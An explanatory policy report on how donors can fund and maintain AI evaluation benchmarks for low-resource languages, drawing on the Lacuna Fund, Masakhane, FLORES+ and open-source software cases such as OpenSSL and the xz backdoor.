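A sector benchmark is a shared test for one field, such as health or education, that developers in many countries can use. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* recommends such benchmarks for low- and middle-income countries, and suggests teaching methods and recognising medical emergencies as subjects. Sharing can save money. If ten countries each wrote their own 1,000-question clinical test, they would spend $350,000 in total to build them. If they instead shared 800 questions and the engineering, and each wrote 200 questions about its own guidelines, they would spend $80,000 in total, plus the cost of translation.

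The think tank also wants funders to support open-source testing software, research on questions such as how to evaluate models in low-resource languages, and companies and consultants that help charities with testing. These proposals would help small charities that can't hire their own engineer but might share one part-time with other charities. But the plan doesn't give anyone the specific job of keeping an existing benchmark up to date. The proposal comes from researchers, evaluators, donors and builders, some of whom could expect to receive the money they are asking for.

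Even a perfect benchmark can't show that a service improves anyone's health. According to the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which drew on 30 experts, technology teams check how well a product performs but often overlook its effect on people, while specialists in measuring social programmes look for effects but may neglect the technology.

Suppose the maternal-health chatbot recognises 95% of danger signs in pregnancy, health workers consult it in 40% of the cases where a danger sign is present, and half of the women it refers reach a clinic. The share of women with danger signs who reach a clinic after a correct answer is

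**0.95 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 19%**

Raising the chatbot's accuracy to 99% would increase this figure only to about 20%, while persuading health workers to consult the chatbot twice as often would increase it to 38%. A benchmark measures accuracy, so it can't show that the other two factors are the problem.

Some of those women would have gone to a clinic anyway, so finding out whether the chatbot helps requires a comparison group. If 50% of women with danger signs normally reach a clinic and the chatbot raises this to 60%, a standard trial needs nearly 400 such women in each group to detect the difference reliably. If one pregnancy in ten involves a danger sign, researchers would have to follow almost 8,000 pregnancies across both groups, and more if they assigned the chatbot to health workers rather than to individual women.

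The trial could take a year or more, and the developer may replace the model before it ends. *Cutting Through the Noise* suggests looking for early signs that predict the final result, such as whether women act on a referral. A funder could pay for one trial to establish that the service works, then rerun the benchmark after each update to check that its advice has not worsened. If health workers started using the chatbot differently, the old trial would no longer be a good guide.

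Several programmes are trying to combine the two kinds of testing. In January 2025, the Agency Fund, a donor that also works directly with charities, started a year-long programme with OpenAI and the Center for Global Development. The Agency Fund's *Agency Fund Accelerator* describes how eight organisations in health, farming and education tested AI tools in existing services. In July 2026, the fund and two other organisations launched *AI Commons for Global Health* (Clinton Health Access Initiative, 2026), a shared effort to make AI work for patients in poorer countries.

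### Who chooses what to measure

Bill Gates makes the best argument for donor money, which is that the people with the greatest needs have little influence over where investment goes. The Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) describes one of them, Gaudence Ngendahayo, a community health worker whom Gates met in Rwanda. She has to judge whether a fever is safe to treat at home, often without a doctor to ask, and she has no budget for testing a chatbot.

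The people a foundation aims to help can't vote it out of office. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute think tank, argues that measures of success in international development tend to reflect what funders value rather than how communities live. For example, many countries met targets for getting children into school while more than half of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries couldn't read a simple text. A donor could make the same mistake with AI by counting the languages a chatbot supports without checking whether its advice is right.

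Aspen Digital's remedy is to survey people who work on a problem, starting with food security, and turn their priorities into benchmarks. This would improve the choice of subjects, but someone would still have to decide which ones to fund. A Google Public Policy Fellow wrote the report, so even criticism of funders' influence can be connected to a company in the field.

Connections between funders and AI companies are common. Microsoft and Google, which both sell AI, supplied credits for LINGUA Africa. The OpenAI Foundation, which in March 2026 pledged $1 billion in grants over a year, controls OpenAI (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants*). An Anthropic team gives charities free or discounted use of its models and also develops evaluation benchmarks as public goods. Gates acknowledges a "potential bias" from his financial ties to the technology industry, but he has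 promised 99% of his remaining wealth to the Gates Foundation and says that profit does not motivate his views.

A company can have good reasons to fund this work. Elizabeth Kelly, who leads the Anthropic team, admitted that its products "lag in many African languages in particular". Better data would help to fix that, benefiting both the company and Kinyarwanda speakers. Their interests differ more over tests. A company that helps to write a benchmark might choose subjects its own model handles well, even unintentionally. And if a charity's credits work only with one company's models, the charity has to spend cash it may not have to compare them with a rival's.

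The Gates Foundation's ties are less direct, but it has its own reason to prefer favourable results. Pollard describes it as focused more on spreading what Gates sees as AI's benefits than on safeguards. A programme officer who has spent $5 million on a chatbot, like a ministry that has bought one, may be reluctant to pay to test its advice.

Funders can reduce these risks cheaply by giving grantees a written right to publish bad results and letting them spend part of any credits on competitors' models. Neither step would help if a donor decided not to fund tests. A few donors also support many of the same organisations, much as a small group of funders supports the evaluators of frontier models. For instance, the Gates Foundation and Google.org both back Masakhane, so a change of strategy at either could affect a large share of the work on African languages.

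### How to pay for year six

The table compares ways of funding a test for longer, based on the worked budget's $26,000 a year for reruns and upkeep. Its figures include the $35,000 cost of building the test and assume that invested money earns 4% a year after inflation.

| Method | What the donor pays | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-off grant for the build | $35,000 | Nobody pays for reruns |
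| Five-year grant | $165,000 | The team needs a new donor in year six |
| Ten-year fund that spends its capital | About $246,000 | The money runs out, though with plenty of warning |
| Permanent endowment | $685,000 | It keeps paying after people stop using the test |
| One-to-one matched funding | $35,000, then $13,000 a year | Users may not raise their half |
| Yearly prize for upkeep | $35,000, then at least $26,000 a year | Teams have to spend money before they know if they will win |

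An endowment is an invested sum that pays for work out of its returns. It protects a maintainer from changes in what donors want to fund, but it costs four times as much as a five-year grant, and a test of chatbots may be pointless in 20 years. The ten-year fund looks like better value. It would also suit a donor like the Gates Foundation, which plans to spend its money and close in 2045.

With matched funding, a donor adds a dollar for every dollar that others contribute. The 40 deployers would have to raise half the cost, which is $13,000 a year, or $325 each. The test is worth $1,200 a year to each of them, so 11 of them could cover that half if the others refused to pay. Their contributions would also show the donor that users still want the test. But a poor clinic may value a test highly and have no money to contribute, so matching can favor users who need help less. To counter this,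 a donor could pay $4 for every $1 from the poorest clinics.

The nearest large example is the $200 million that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have promised over four years for health, education and other programmes. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reports that Anthropic's half consists of staff support and credits for its Claude models, while the foundation provides grants, programme design and expertise. Credits can pay for rerunning an evaluation on Claude, but the clinicians who grade the answers have to be paid in cash.

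Prizes are a poor way to pay for maintenance. If two equally good teams each had to spend $26,000 for a 50% chance of winning, the prize would need to be at least $52,000 for either to break even on average. It would be better to choose one maintainer and pay it after it publishes each year's results. Aspen Digital suggests a broader version for AI in development, results-based financing, in which a funder pays for verified outcomes. A small team would still need some of the money in advance to pay its graders.

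Funders could start by changing the terms of ordinary grants. The version of the clinical test that covers three models a year costs $15,500 a year to run and maintain. Building it and keeping it going for four years would cost $97,000, just within the $100,000 in cash that LINGUA Africa suggests for a benchmark or tool. The funder would only have to spread the payments over four years and release each one when the team publishes a rerun.

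## What happened to low-resource language datasets and benchmarks after they were funded

Donors were paying for datasets in low-resource languages long before the Gates Foundation's 2026 pledge, and the older grants suggest what happens once the money runs out. The record is most complete for African languages. Many of the files are still online, but it is much harder to find anyone whose job is to correct them or rerun the tests.

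### How many languages have a test

Marivate puts the number of African languages at 2,144. AfroBench, a major benchmark, covers 64 of them, or 3%. Language models built specifically for African languages support 20, or just under 1%. At least 150 have some kind of speech recognition.

These counts are independent, so the 20 languages with a regional model need not be among the 64 in AfroBench. If all 20 are, AfroBench covers 44 languages that have no regional model. If some aren't, people may be using a regional model in a language that AfroBench doesn't cover.

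The number of languages covered also depends on what counts as coverage. Marivate says that fewer than 80 African languages appear in any benchmark, while the *Sahara Benchmark Documentation*, from the UBC-NLP research group at the University of British Columbia, claims 517 "languages and varieties" for Sahara alone. The group's earlier language identification tool, AfroLID, also covers 517, so for most of these languages Sahara probably tests only whether a model can tell which language a text is in. That ability helps with sorting documents, but testing it doesn't show whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice.

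More people have some coverage than the 3% suggests, because AfroBench includes widely spoken languages such as Swahili and Hausa. Other regions have similar gaps. According to Marivate, the SEACrowd project covers 36 of about 1,300 indigenous languages in South-East Asia, and benchmarks for the Americas cover fewer than 25 of more than 1,000.

### The Lacuna Fund's first three years

The Lacuna Fund was the first large attempt to fill these gaps with grants. The Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and Canada's International Development Research Centre started it in 2020, and other donors joined later. Its mission included maintaining datasets as well as creating them.

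The best evidence on what happened after funding is the *Lacuna Fund Learning and Evaluation Report* (Chinyamakobvu, Govender and colleagues, 2023). Lacuna Fund put about $9.4 million into 59 projects between 2020 and 2022, including 21 language projects that received about $110,000 each on average. By August 2023, 17 of the 59 projects had finished, publishing more than 30 datasets between them.

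People had downloaded the datasets 407,500 times, but 312,000 of those downloads (77%) were of a single dataset. Researchers had cited the whole collection only 19 times. In a survey of 48 potential users, three had downloaded a dataset from the fund's website and 34 didn't know the datasets existed.

The evaluators report that 86% of projects had a sustainability plan or were writing one, but they did not assess how detailed the plans were or how long they would last. The most common strategy was to build a model with the data. This may show that a dataset is useful, but it doesn't correct any errors in the data. Grantees reported no measures to keep their data accurate and current, mainly because they were still trying to publish it.

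One of the fund's donors sponsored the evaluation, and most projects were unfinished at the time, so the 86% is best read as a measure of intentions in 2023.

Some costs were already outlasting the grants. Lacuna Fund's *2020 Grantee Lessons Learned* (2023) describes teams whose free cloud storage was too small for their images and who would still need hosting after the grant ended. One project had served four local governments, and another 280 now wanted the same service. Chinyamakobvu and colleagues mention free Google credits that ran out six months into a twelve-month project. The fund responded with planning help, such as Develop Local's *AI Training Dataset Sustainability Toolkit*, which gives grantees checklists for choosing a host and helping others find their data. Such advice is most useful at publication, but it doesn't pay for later maintenance, such as answering emails about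 wrong labels three years on.

### Who answers for the datasets now

By July 2025 the fund had enabled more than 75 datasets, 44 of which were available through its website (Lacuna Fund, 2025). The other 31 or so may not be lost, since some may have been unfinished and privacy law had kept at least one earlier dataset from open release.

That month the fund handed its management to institutions in Africa and Latin America: the African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi, Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, the African research community Masakhane, and two groups at the University of Pretoria. The fund stopped updating its website but promised to keep it online until a new one was ready.

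Grantees still own their datasets after the handover under Lacuna Fund's *Intellectual Property Policy* (2020), which normally requires them to release the data under an open licence. Someone who finds a mistake in a Luganda speech dataset therefore has to reach the team that made it, and that team may have had no money for the work since its grant ended. The fund's new managers can pass on a complaint, but the policy doesn't require them to fix the data.

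The University of Pretoria group is building a replacement website. Lacuna Fund's *Data Catalog* describes it as a prototype that copies its entries from a Google spreadsheet every day at noon. Grantees add or change their own rows. The design is simple and sensible, since almost anyone can edit a spreadsheet, and the group also saves regular backups. But the daily update copies whatever is in the spreadsheet, so the catalogue will look freshly updated even if a grantee's link has stopped working or the data behind it is wrong.

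The Nairobi centre now acts as the fund's secretariat. Soy, in *Advancing the AI Frontier in the Global South through Quality Datasets*, describes a meeting the centre hosted in January 2026, as the fund's current strategy was ending. Soy lists who uses the data, and how much, among the questions that still need answers. The same questions had been hard to answer in the 2023 evaluation. A month after the meeting, Chenai Chair, who leads Masakhane's African Languages Hub, said that the Hub was working with the fund to locate its datasets and keep them accessible (Chair (2026), in *Linguistic Diversity*).

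At least some of the funded datasets are still easy to find. Masakhane's *Lacuna Funded Project* lists three sets of language data from one grant, with named coordinators for each language. Two of them, a news translation dataset called MAFAND and a set of grammatical labels called MasakhaPOS, are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Masakhane's *AfroBench* collection there lists MAFAND as last updated in September 2023 and MasakhaPOS in February 2024.

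Those dates are less worrying than they look. A grammar dataset can go years without an update because the parts of speech in a 2022 news story don't change, whereas a set of medical answers can't. Researchers also included both datasets in AfroBench, so anyone who runs that benchmark now uses data from the Lacuna grant, perhaps without knowing it. Inclusion in a larger benchmark may do more to keep a small dataset in use than its own sustainability plan does, but it also spreads any errors further.

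### What a living benchmark needs

CLEAR Global, a non-profit that works on language access, ran a programme on African language AI from September 2024 to March 2026 with Gates Foundation funding. It concluded that benchmarks are "living systems, not static PDFs" and need version numbers, fixed formats for submitting results, audit logs and a maintenance budget.

Version numbers, a fixed submission format and a log become important when a test needs correcting. CLEAR Global's partners found that some Kikuyu speech data stored letters such as ũ in two different ways, as one character or as a "u" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on a screen, but simple scoring software treats them as different, so it can mark a correct word wrong. Suppose a maintainer fixes this and a model's score rises from 70% to 74%. Without a version number, the model appears to have improved. Without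 a fixed submission format, the maintainer may be unable to rescore old results, and without a log, nobody can tell which results came from the faulty scorer.

The Kikuyu data, which the partners were using to train speech recognition, had other faults, including recordings with no transcript. After training on about 140 hours of it, the best model still got 25% of words wrong. A similar model trained on 250 hours of Kinyarwanda got 11% wrong, and doubling the data to 500 hours only reduced that to 9.6%. The comparison is rough because the languages and amounts of data differ. Still, a funder choosing between more Kinyarwanda recordings and cleaning up the Kikuyu ones should probably pay for the cleaning.

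CLEAR Global also supported a challenge that received 8,000 entries predicting how Kenyan clinicians would respond to medical scenarios. This is close to the test a clinic would want when choosing a chatbot. But further materials are available "upon request", so access depends on someone being there to reply.

The largest benchmarks from the project are Sahara, for text, and SimbaBench, for speech. Both have public leaderboards, and Sahara already follows some of CLEAR Global's advice. Under Sahara's *Submission Guidelines*, a team sends its results through a standard form and receives its scores privately. To appear on the main leaderboard, a model must have results for all 18 tasks and be publicly available on Hugging Face, and the team must email a request. These rules make the scores easier to compare, but they also prevent outsiders from adding closed commercial models, the kind a ministry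 is most likely to buy. Ministries therefore depend on the university group to test those models.

It is unclear whether either leaderboard is up to date. Sahara's documentation mentions 16 tasks, but its submission rules require 18, so someone changed one page without the other. UBC-NLP's *Africa* collection on Hugging Face was last updated in July 2025, but it is separate from the leaderboards, which the group may have updated since. There is even less evidence about whether SimbaBench is current. CLEAR Global links to both leaderboards but doesn't name anyone who will add new models now that the grant has ended. A ministry can quickly check a leaderboard by looking at the release date of the newest model listed. If that model is more than a year old, the ranking is out of date.

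### Masakhane and the limits of volunteering

Masakhane began as a volunteer network of African researchers. *Natural Language Processing for African Languages* (Adelani, 2022) describes its participatory method, in which native speakers, data curators, programmers and evaluation specialists work on a dataset together.

MasakhaNER is a dataset for testing whether software can pick out the names of people, places and organisations in news stories. A coordinator for each language finds native speakers and supervises them as they label sentences. Other community members check the quality and run the first models on the data, and the community publishes everything. To limit the cost, Adelani and his colleagues aimed for small sets, such as 2,000 sentences per language.

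The first version covered 10 languages. The second covered about 20 and more than doubled the data for the original 10. This is good evidence that a community can return to a resource and improve it, which few of the projects in this section have done. But the second version received Lacuna funding, so it doesn't show that volunteers can do this without funding.

Masakhane has moved towards paid work. According to the Masakhane African Languages Hub, one of its senior staff has managed more than $1 million in funding for language projects. In January 2026 the Hub opened its own grant programme for 50 languages, which included money for benchmarking studies (iAfrica, which reports on African technology). A few months later it was choosing the winners of LINGUA Africa. Masakhane's years of volunteer work seem to have produced a network of people who know how to do the work and whom donors trust.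 That network has lasted longer than any single grant, but it now depends on several of the donors that supported the Lacuna Fund.

Volunteers are also less suited to long or repetitive work. Marivate warns of fatigue and dropout in long projects, which leave some languages with much less data than others. Rescoring ten chatbots every year lacks the excitement of adding your own language to a dataset for the first time, and a nurse who agreed to help once may reasonably decline to do it a fourth time.

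### How Meta's test became FLORES+

A company can also give its benchmark to a community. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, released FLORES-101 in 2021 to test machine translation. They took about 3,000 sentences from English Wikimedia sites and paid professionals to translate them into 100 other languages. Because every language has the same sentences, the benchmark can test translation directly between any two of them, such as Hausa and Zulu. A year later, Meta extended it to about 200 languages.

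The Open Language Data Initiative, a group of researchers from several institutions, later took over the dataset and renamed the maintained version FLORES+. To add a language, contributors translate the sentences by hand, document who did the work and how they checked it, and submit the result for review. Contributors can also submit corrections to existing translations. The initiative then publishes a new version.

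Abdulmumin and colleagues (2024), cited by Marivate, corrected Meta's translation test for four African languages (Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu) when researchers were already using it widely. The translations contained errors even though paid professionals had produced them and Meta had checked them.

Under the new arrangement, the initiative ran the work as a task at a machine translation conference in 2024 and accepted ten submissions covering 16 languages. Some submissions were new, and others repaired existing work. Researchers had a reason to contribute because a correction led to a publication. This partly solves the problem with LatamBoard, where a university gets little recognition for fixing an old test.

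FLORES+ is probably the strongest evidence that a benchmark can outlive its first sponsor's interest, but it had advantages that a clinical test in one language would lack. Meta had already paid for the expensive part, and translation researchers worldwide were using the result. Even after a corrected version is published, some people will keep using the copy they downloaded in 2022, so their scores will not be comparable with newer ones.

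### Charging outside companies

Researchers at Lelapa AI, a South African company, and their partners introduced the Esethu Framework in 2025 to fund a dataset's growth with income from the dataset. The group included Marivate, who recommends this kind of approach.

A team pays native speakers to create an initial dataset, then releases it under a licence that favours African users and requires outside companies to pay for commercial use. The income goes back into the community, mainly as pay for speakers who collect and check more data, and the larger dataset should then attract more customers. The first example was a set of recordings of people reading aloud in isiXhosa, one of South Africa's official languages.

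The recordings prove that a team can produce and license data in this way, but it matters more whether foreign companies will then pay for the data or go without it. Neither the 2025 paper nor the adoption of similar licences establishes that enough will pay. Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform, offers a collection of Ugandan radio clips for research and non-commercial use under one such licence, NOODL, but the collection has only about 350 clips, all in English so far.

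An evaluation looks hard to fund through access fees. The developer in the earlier example expected to earn $20,000 from its maternal-health customers over five years, so it would never pay more than $4,000 a year for access. Covering the $26,000 annual cost of reruns and upkeep would take seven such developers, all competing for the same 40 deployers. Recordings for training are easier to sell because they can improve a product for millions of speakers. A community could use income from its speech data to subsidise an evaluation.

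Karya, an Indian organisation that Marivate gives as a model, has gone further in sharing income. It pays people well above local rates to record and label data, and passes on proceeds to them when it resells the data. This is promising for large Indian languages, but a language with 50,000 speakers is unlikely to attract a second buyer.

The FLORES+ approach to corrections looks easiest to copy for the Kinyarwanda test, with a paid coordinator and perhaps a yearly workshop where clinicians get credit for their fixes. Licence fees would be a bonus, but it would be reckless to rely on them in the budget.

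### When more money mostly raises pay

All three approaches need people who know the language well and can judge an answer. Marivate calls the shortage of such people the "Annotation Scarcity Paradox". Developers can build and extend models faster than communities can supply people to check them, so more results are reported without better grounds for trusting them. Open-ended chatbots have made the shortage worse, because judging their advice takes knowledge of the culture as well as the language.

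If this is right, a sudden increase in funding could raise pay more than output. Suppose 20 nurses who speak a particular language can each spare 100 hours a year to review answers at $30 an hour. A budget of $60,000 buys all 2,000 hours. If a second donor adds another $60,000 and the nurses can't work more hours at any price, spending both budgets would double their pay to $60 an hour for the same 2,000 hours of review.

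In practice, higher pay would attract some extra hours. Economists describe the response with an elasticity, ε, which is the percentage increase in hours when pay rises by 1%. If the budget doubles,

**hours increase by a factor of 2^(ε / (1 + ε))**

| Elasticity (ε) | Pay per hour after the budget doubles | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | $48 | 2,520 |
| 1 | $42 | 2,830 |
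| 3 | $36 | 3,360 |

Nobody has measured ε for reviewers in African languages. Marivate, who works in the field, wrote a narrative review of selected work that contains no data on pay. Other evidence is mixed. The HealMed team couldn't recruit enough clinicians to score answers in Swahili and Zulu, which is consistent with the paradox. But Marivate cites research on African data workers who earn very little, even though scarce workers ought to be able to ask for more.

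The most likely explanation is that these are different groups. Many people can label a violent image, but few can assess advice about pre-eclampsia in Zulu. Low pay might also reflect a lack of competing employers. A donor or company that buys most of the work can keep pay down even if reviewers are scarce, and raising pay could then attract many more. Funders could help settle this by publishing what they pay, how many hours of work they get and how long each post takes to fill. Marivate already wants researchers to report team sizes and pay.

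In CLEAR Global's work on synthetic speech, ratings sometimes depended more on the linguist than on the model. A reliable score therefore needs several reviewers per answer, which adds to the shortage of reviewers. With three per answer, 2,000 hours cover only a third as many answers. Staff changes can also distort results over time. If a generous reviewer replaces a strict one, every chatbot appears to improve. Having both score the same hundred answers before the first one leaves would show how much their ratings differ.

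The timing of grants matters more when reviewers are scarce. In the example, $120,000 spent in one year buys between 2,000 and 3,360 reviewer hours, depending on ε. Spread over two years, it buys 4,000 hours at the original pay. This is a good reason to fund work slowly and steadily, especially now that 60 organisations have promised to expand into neglected languages within the same five years.

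Over time, money can also increase the number of reviewers. One Lacuna grantee told Chinyamakobvu and colleagues that the project was one reason their university was starting a language technology programme, with French support for a diploma. Training is slow, but it is the only one of these measures that reduces the shortage. A donor who hires nurses away from a clinic to grade chatbots may leave fewer nurses to treat the patients the chatbots are supposed to help.

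### Openness and community control

The Lacuna Fund normally required open licences, which have helped its datasets survive. Anyone may keep a copy, so the data doesn't disappear if its host does, and the builders of AfroBench could reuse it without negotiating with every team. But a large technology company may also use it without paying or telling the speakers. Twelve of the 20 grantees whom Chinyamakobvu and colleagues interviewed described difficulties with open data, and the evaluators observe that sharing a dataset brings its makers little economic benefit.

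A team can't easily reverse an open release, because the standard open licence that the fund suggested for data can't be withdrawn from people who already have a copy. A community that wants to charge outside companies, as under Esethu, has to decide this before the first release or hope that those companies will pay for later additions.

Some communities don't want their language digitised at all. Chair has seen younger people who hoped to record a language as a link to their families, while their elders refused because they considered the language personal. She also warns that governments and companies could use language technology for surveillance. She argues that a project must record and respect a refusal, although she admits it is often unclear who has the right to speak for a language.

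Refusing to take part also has a drawback for a community. A developer can still train on text that is already online and offer a chatbot in the community's language, and without a test, speakers can't measure how bad its advice is. A community might therefore refuse to supply training data but agree to a small private test, which it could use to warn people about a poor product.

Tests are easier to reconcile with community control than training data is, because secrecy protects a test from contamination but makes training data useless to most developers. Soy describes tiered access, in which the public can see part of a dataset and approved researchers can apply for the rest. For a test, this would work much like the split between published and private questions described earlier, with a local university holding the private ones.

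A private test can be lost when the people who hold it leave, because nobody else has a copy. The university would need to leave the questions and scoring guide with a second institution, under an agreement that states who takes over if the university stops running the test.

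## What open-source software shows about paying for maintenance

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, use and change for free. Like an open benchmark, it costs money to write and maintain, but most of its users pay nothing. It also has a much longer history than language datasets. Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, dates from 1991.

Many people can depend on a program without knowing that it has little funding. Nadia Eghbal's *Roads and Bridges* (Ford Foundation, 2016) describes OpenSSL, free encryption software that two-thirds of web servers were using by 2014. The foundation that handled its finances never received more than $2,000 a year in donations, and consulting work paid for just one full-time developer. In April 2014, engineers found Heartbleed, a bug that could expose passwords and credit card numbers and had been in the software since 2011.

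Part of the problem is that people can download a program without its maintainers knowing, and they rarely ask who maintains it. Steve Marquess, who later ran OpenSSL's finances, had assumed that the team was large and well funded until he learned that its main developer earned a fifth of what Marquess did.

### Why more users don't mean more repairs

Many people could fix a popular program, but each can wait for someone else to do it. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) cites a model in which adding developers doesn't necessarily make a program more likely to exist, because each developer then has a stronger reason to free ride.

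A simpler model shows how this can happen. Suppose a repair is worth v to each of n users, would cost any one of them c, and they can't coordinate. If the chance that nobody else will make the repair is above c/v, it pays to do it yourself. If it is below c/v, it pays to wait. The users' behaviour settles where the two are equal, and the probability that nobody makes the repair is then

**(c / v)^(n / (n − 1))**

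If a repair is worth $1,000 to each user and costs $500, it goes undone 25% of the time with two users, 46% with ten and almost 50% with a thousand.

Real programmers also have other reasons to help. Lerner and Tirole looked at four projects, including Linux and the web server Apache, and found that many contributors were solving problems they had met at work. Others wanted to impress their peers or future employers. That motive is stronger when those people will see the work and can judge the programmer's talent from it. So it attracts programmers to difficult problems in popular projects, but gives them less reason to answer users' questions or make sure a new version still works with old files.

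Four case studies can't establish how common each motive is, but other data suggest that steady contributors are rare. Lerner and Tirole cite an analysis of 3,149 projects in which more than three-quarters of the nearly 13,000 contributors had contributed only once, while the top tenth had written 72% of the code. A project with many contributors can therefore still depend on a few people.

Eghbal adds that medium-sized projects are often the worst off, because they need a lot of work but are not prominent enough to attract sponsors. Small projects need little maintenance, and companies support very large ones such as Linux. A clinical test in Kinyarwanda has a worse version of this problem, because it needs regular expert work and may have only 40 users.

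### Two values that differ by a factor of 2,000

In 2024 Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School published two estimates of what widely used open-source software was worth in 2020: $4.15 billion and $8.8 trillion. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, explains that the first is the cost of rewriting all of it once, and the second is what it would cost if every company had to write its own copy of each program it uses.

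For a program that costs c to write and has n companies using it, the two calculations are

**replacement cost = c**

**use value = c × n**

A program that costs $50,000 to write and is used by 2,000 companies adds $50,000 to the first total and $100 million to the second. The ratio between the totals, about 2,100, is the average number of companies using each program, weighted by what the program cost to write.

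Whitacre objects that companies wouldn't write 2,000 copies of the same program, because someone would write it once and sell it to the rest. The researchers tried this assumption in an appendix and got $177 million. That figure is hard to accept too, since it is far below the $4.15 billion cost of writing the software, which sellers would have to recover.

By the same calculations, the clinical test in the worked budget would cost $35,000 to write once and $1.4 million if all 40 deployers wrote their own. But the test is worth only $240,000 to them in total, so a funder should be wary of a proposal that cites the $1.4 million as evidence of the test's value.

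Neither estimate includes future maintenance. The number of developers is more useful for estimating that cost. About 3,000 developers account for around 95% of the $8.8 trillion, according to Heise's *Harvard study*. Employing all of them at an assumed $150,000 each would cost $450 million a year, or about 0.01% of the $3.4 trillion that companies spent on software in 2020. Industry could easily afford this, but it is difficult to get companies to agree on who should pay.

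### How an attacker became the maintainer of xz

XZ Utils, or xz, is a free program for compressing files. Schneier explains in *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* that it is on hundreds of millions of computers and that one volunteer, Lasse Collin, had been in charge of it since 2009.

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small, harmless improvements. The following spring, other accounts started complaining about how slowly he was working. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reproduces the messages and concludes that the accounts were probably fakes, created to make Collin give Tan more control. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". One of the accounts expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand part of the work to someone else.

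By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan first published a new version. In February 2024 Tan released a version with a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to take control of other people's computers. That version was a few weeks from reaching most of the world's servers when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer working in his spare time, noticed that it was using an odd amount of processing power, investigated, and found the backdoor.

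Mensching (2024), in *A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects*, points out that the attack began when a maintainer was burnt out and only the attacker offered to help. Tan would have been hard to spot from the quality of the early work, because attackers like this gain trust by making real contributions (Uren, 2024, *Corporate Freeloading Makes Open Source Vulnerable*). A rule requiring two maintainers would not have prevented the attack either, because Tan was the second maintainer.

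Money might have helped if it had paid for a colleague whose identity and employer Collin could check. A salary for Collin alone would have done less, since he was also unwell. He still had to clean up after the attack. He released safe versions in May 2024 and opened an account for donations in January 2025, according to his page about the attack, Tukaani's *xz backdoor*.

Spies have less reason to target a clinical test, but someone with a conflict of interest could gain control of it in a similar way. If the doctor who maintains the test is exhausted, the only person offering to take over may work for a company whose chatbot it evaluates. A ministry can reduce the risk by requiring a second clinician, with no ties to any supplier, to approve every change to the reference answers.

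### Who has paid for upkeep, and what they got

Governments, companies and customers have all tried to pay for the maintenance of free software.

| Source of money | Who pays | What the money buys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Tech Agency | The German government | Work on chosen projects for a fixed period | Direct support for upkeep, though xz had too little help |
| Pledges after Log4Shell | Large technology companies | Security tools and staff time | Useful tools, but less support than promised |
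| Red Hat's subscriptions | Business customers | Support for free software | More than $2 billion a year in revenue |
| New funding for OpenSSL | Donors, after Heartbleed | Four full-time staff for three years | More developers, but the consulting work dried up |
| Hugging Face's takeover of ggml.ai | Hugging Face | Full-time jobs for the core developers | Secure jobs, with one company as the employer |

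Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, pays developers to maintain and improve software that others depend on. In 2023, it committed €1 million to GNOME, a desktop for Linux, for work on accessibility and security until the end of 2024. The agency is unusual in paying for work that attracts little credit, but its contracts still end. A fund also has to find projects before they fail. Fiona Krakenbürger, the fund's co-founder, said in DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024) that xz had not received the support it needed. In a statement shared by Manojlovic (2024) in *xz incident shows the need for structural change*, the fund said it expected more incidents like the xz backdoor.

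Company pledges are less reliable. After Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a popular free program, was found in November 2021, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others pledged more than $30 million in services, infrastructure and staff. Schneier's 2024 claim that they never delivered is probably too harsh. Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2025 that the effort had produced useful tools, such as one that lets developers sign their code to prevent tampering, but companies had provided less than they promised. Aeva Black, who had led the US government's work on open-source security, said that several companies moved developers to AI after ChatGPT came out. Microsoft and Google say they remain committed, and Amazon says it now invests more than it did just after Log4Shell.

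The pledges are a reason to ask for cash when companies promise to support language benchmarks, because a company can reassign its engineers at any time but can't easily take back money it has paid.

Red Hat has had more success by giving away its software and selling support that businesses need. This gives the company a reason to maintain the parts its customers use, though not necessarily anything else. Eghbal quotes a Python developer who complained that maintainers working for Red Hat had demanded unpaid work from him. An evaluator could likewise give away a test and charge hospitals for help using it, but it would need enough hospitals that could pay.

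Foundations can pool money from many companies. The Linux Foundation, for instance, pays Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, a steady salary so that he can concentrate on engineering. But temporary funding can displace a project's other income, as it did at OpenSSL. The first donations after Heartbleed came to only about $9,000, but later funding was enough to hire four people for three years. Because everyone was working full-time on the software, nobody had time for consulting, and the project lost the clients Marquess had spent years finding. He feared that it could end up worse off than before once the money ran out.

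A funder can avoid this by asking what income a project already has. If a team earns $15,000 a year from advising clinics and a three-year grant leaves it no time for that work, it could lose the clients it will need in year four. Paying for an extra person would be safer than buying all the existing team's time. Eghbal also recommends long-term support and warns that money alone won't solve the problem, since projects depend on people's willingness to work together.

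### OpenRefine runs short of grants

OpenRefine is a free program for cleaning up messy data, such as a spreadsheet in which the same town has three different spellings. The project needs about $140,000 a year, most of it for a small team that includes one developer-support role. OpenRefine's *Funding Opportunities 2025* is an unusually frank account of trying to raise that money.

The project's grants were due to end in December 2025. It could keep its minimal team until 30 April 2026 by accepting a deficit of $36,184 and adding a $25,000 award from the FLOSS Fund. The award is generous for an open-source donation, but it covers only about nine weeks of the project's annual budget.

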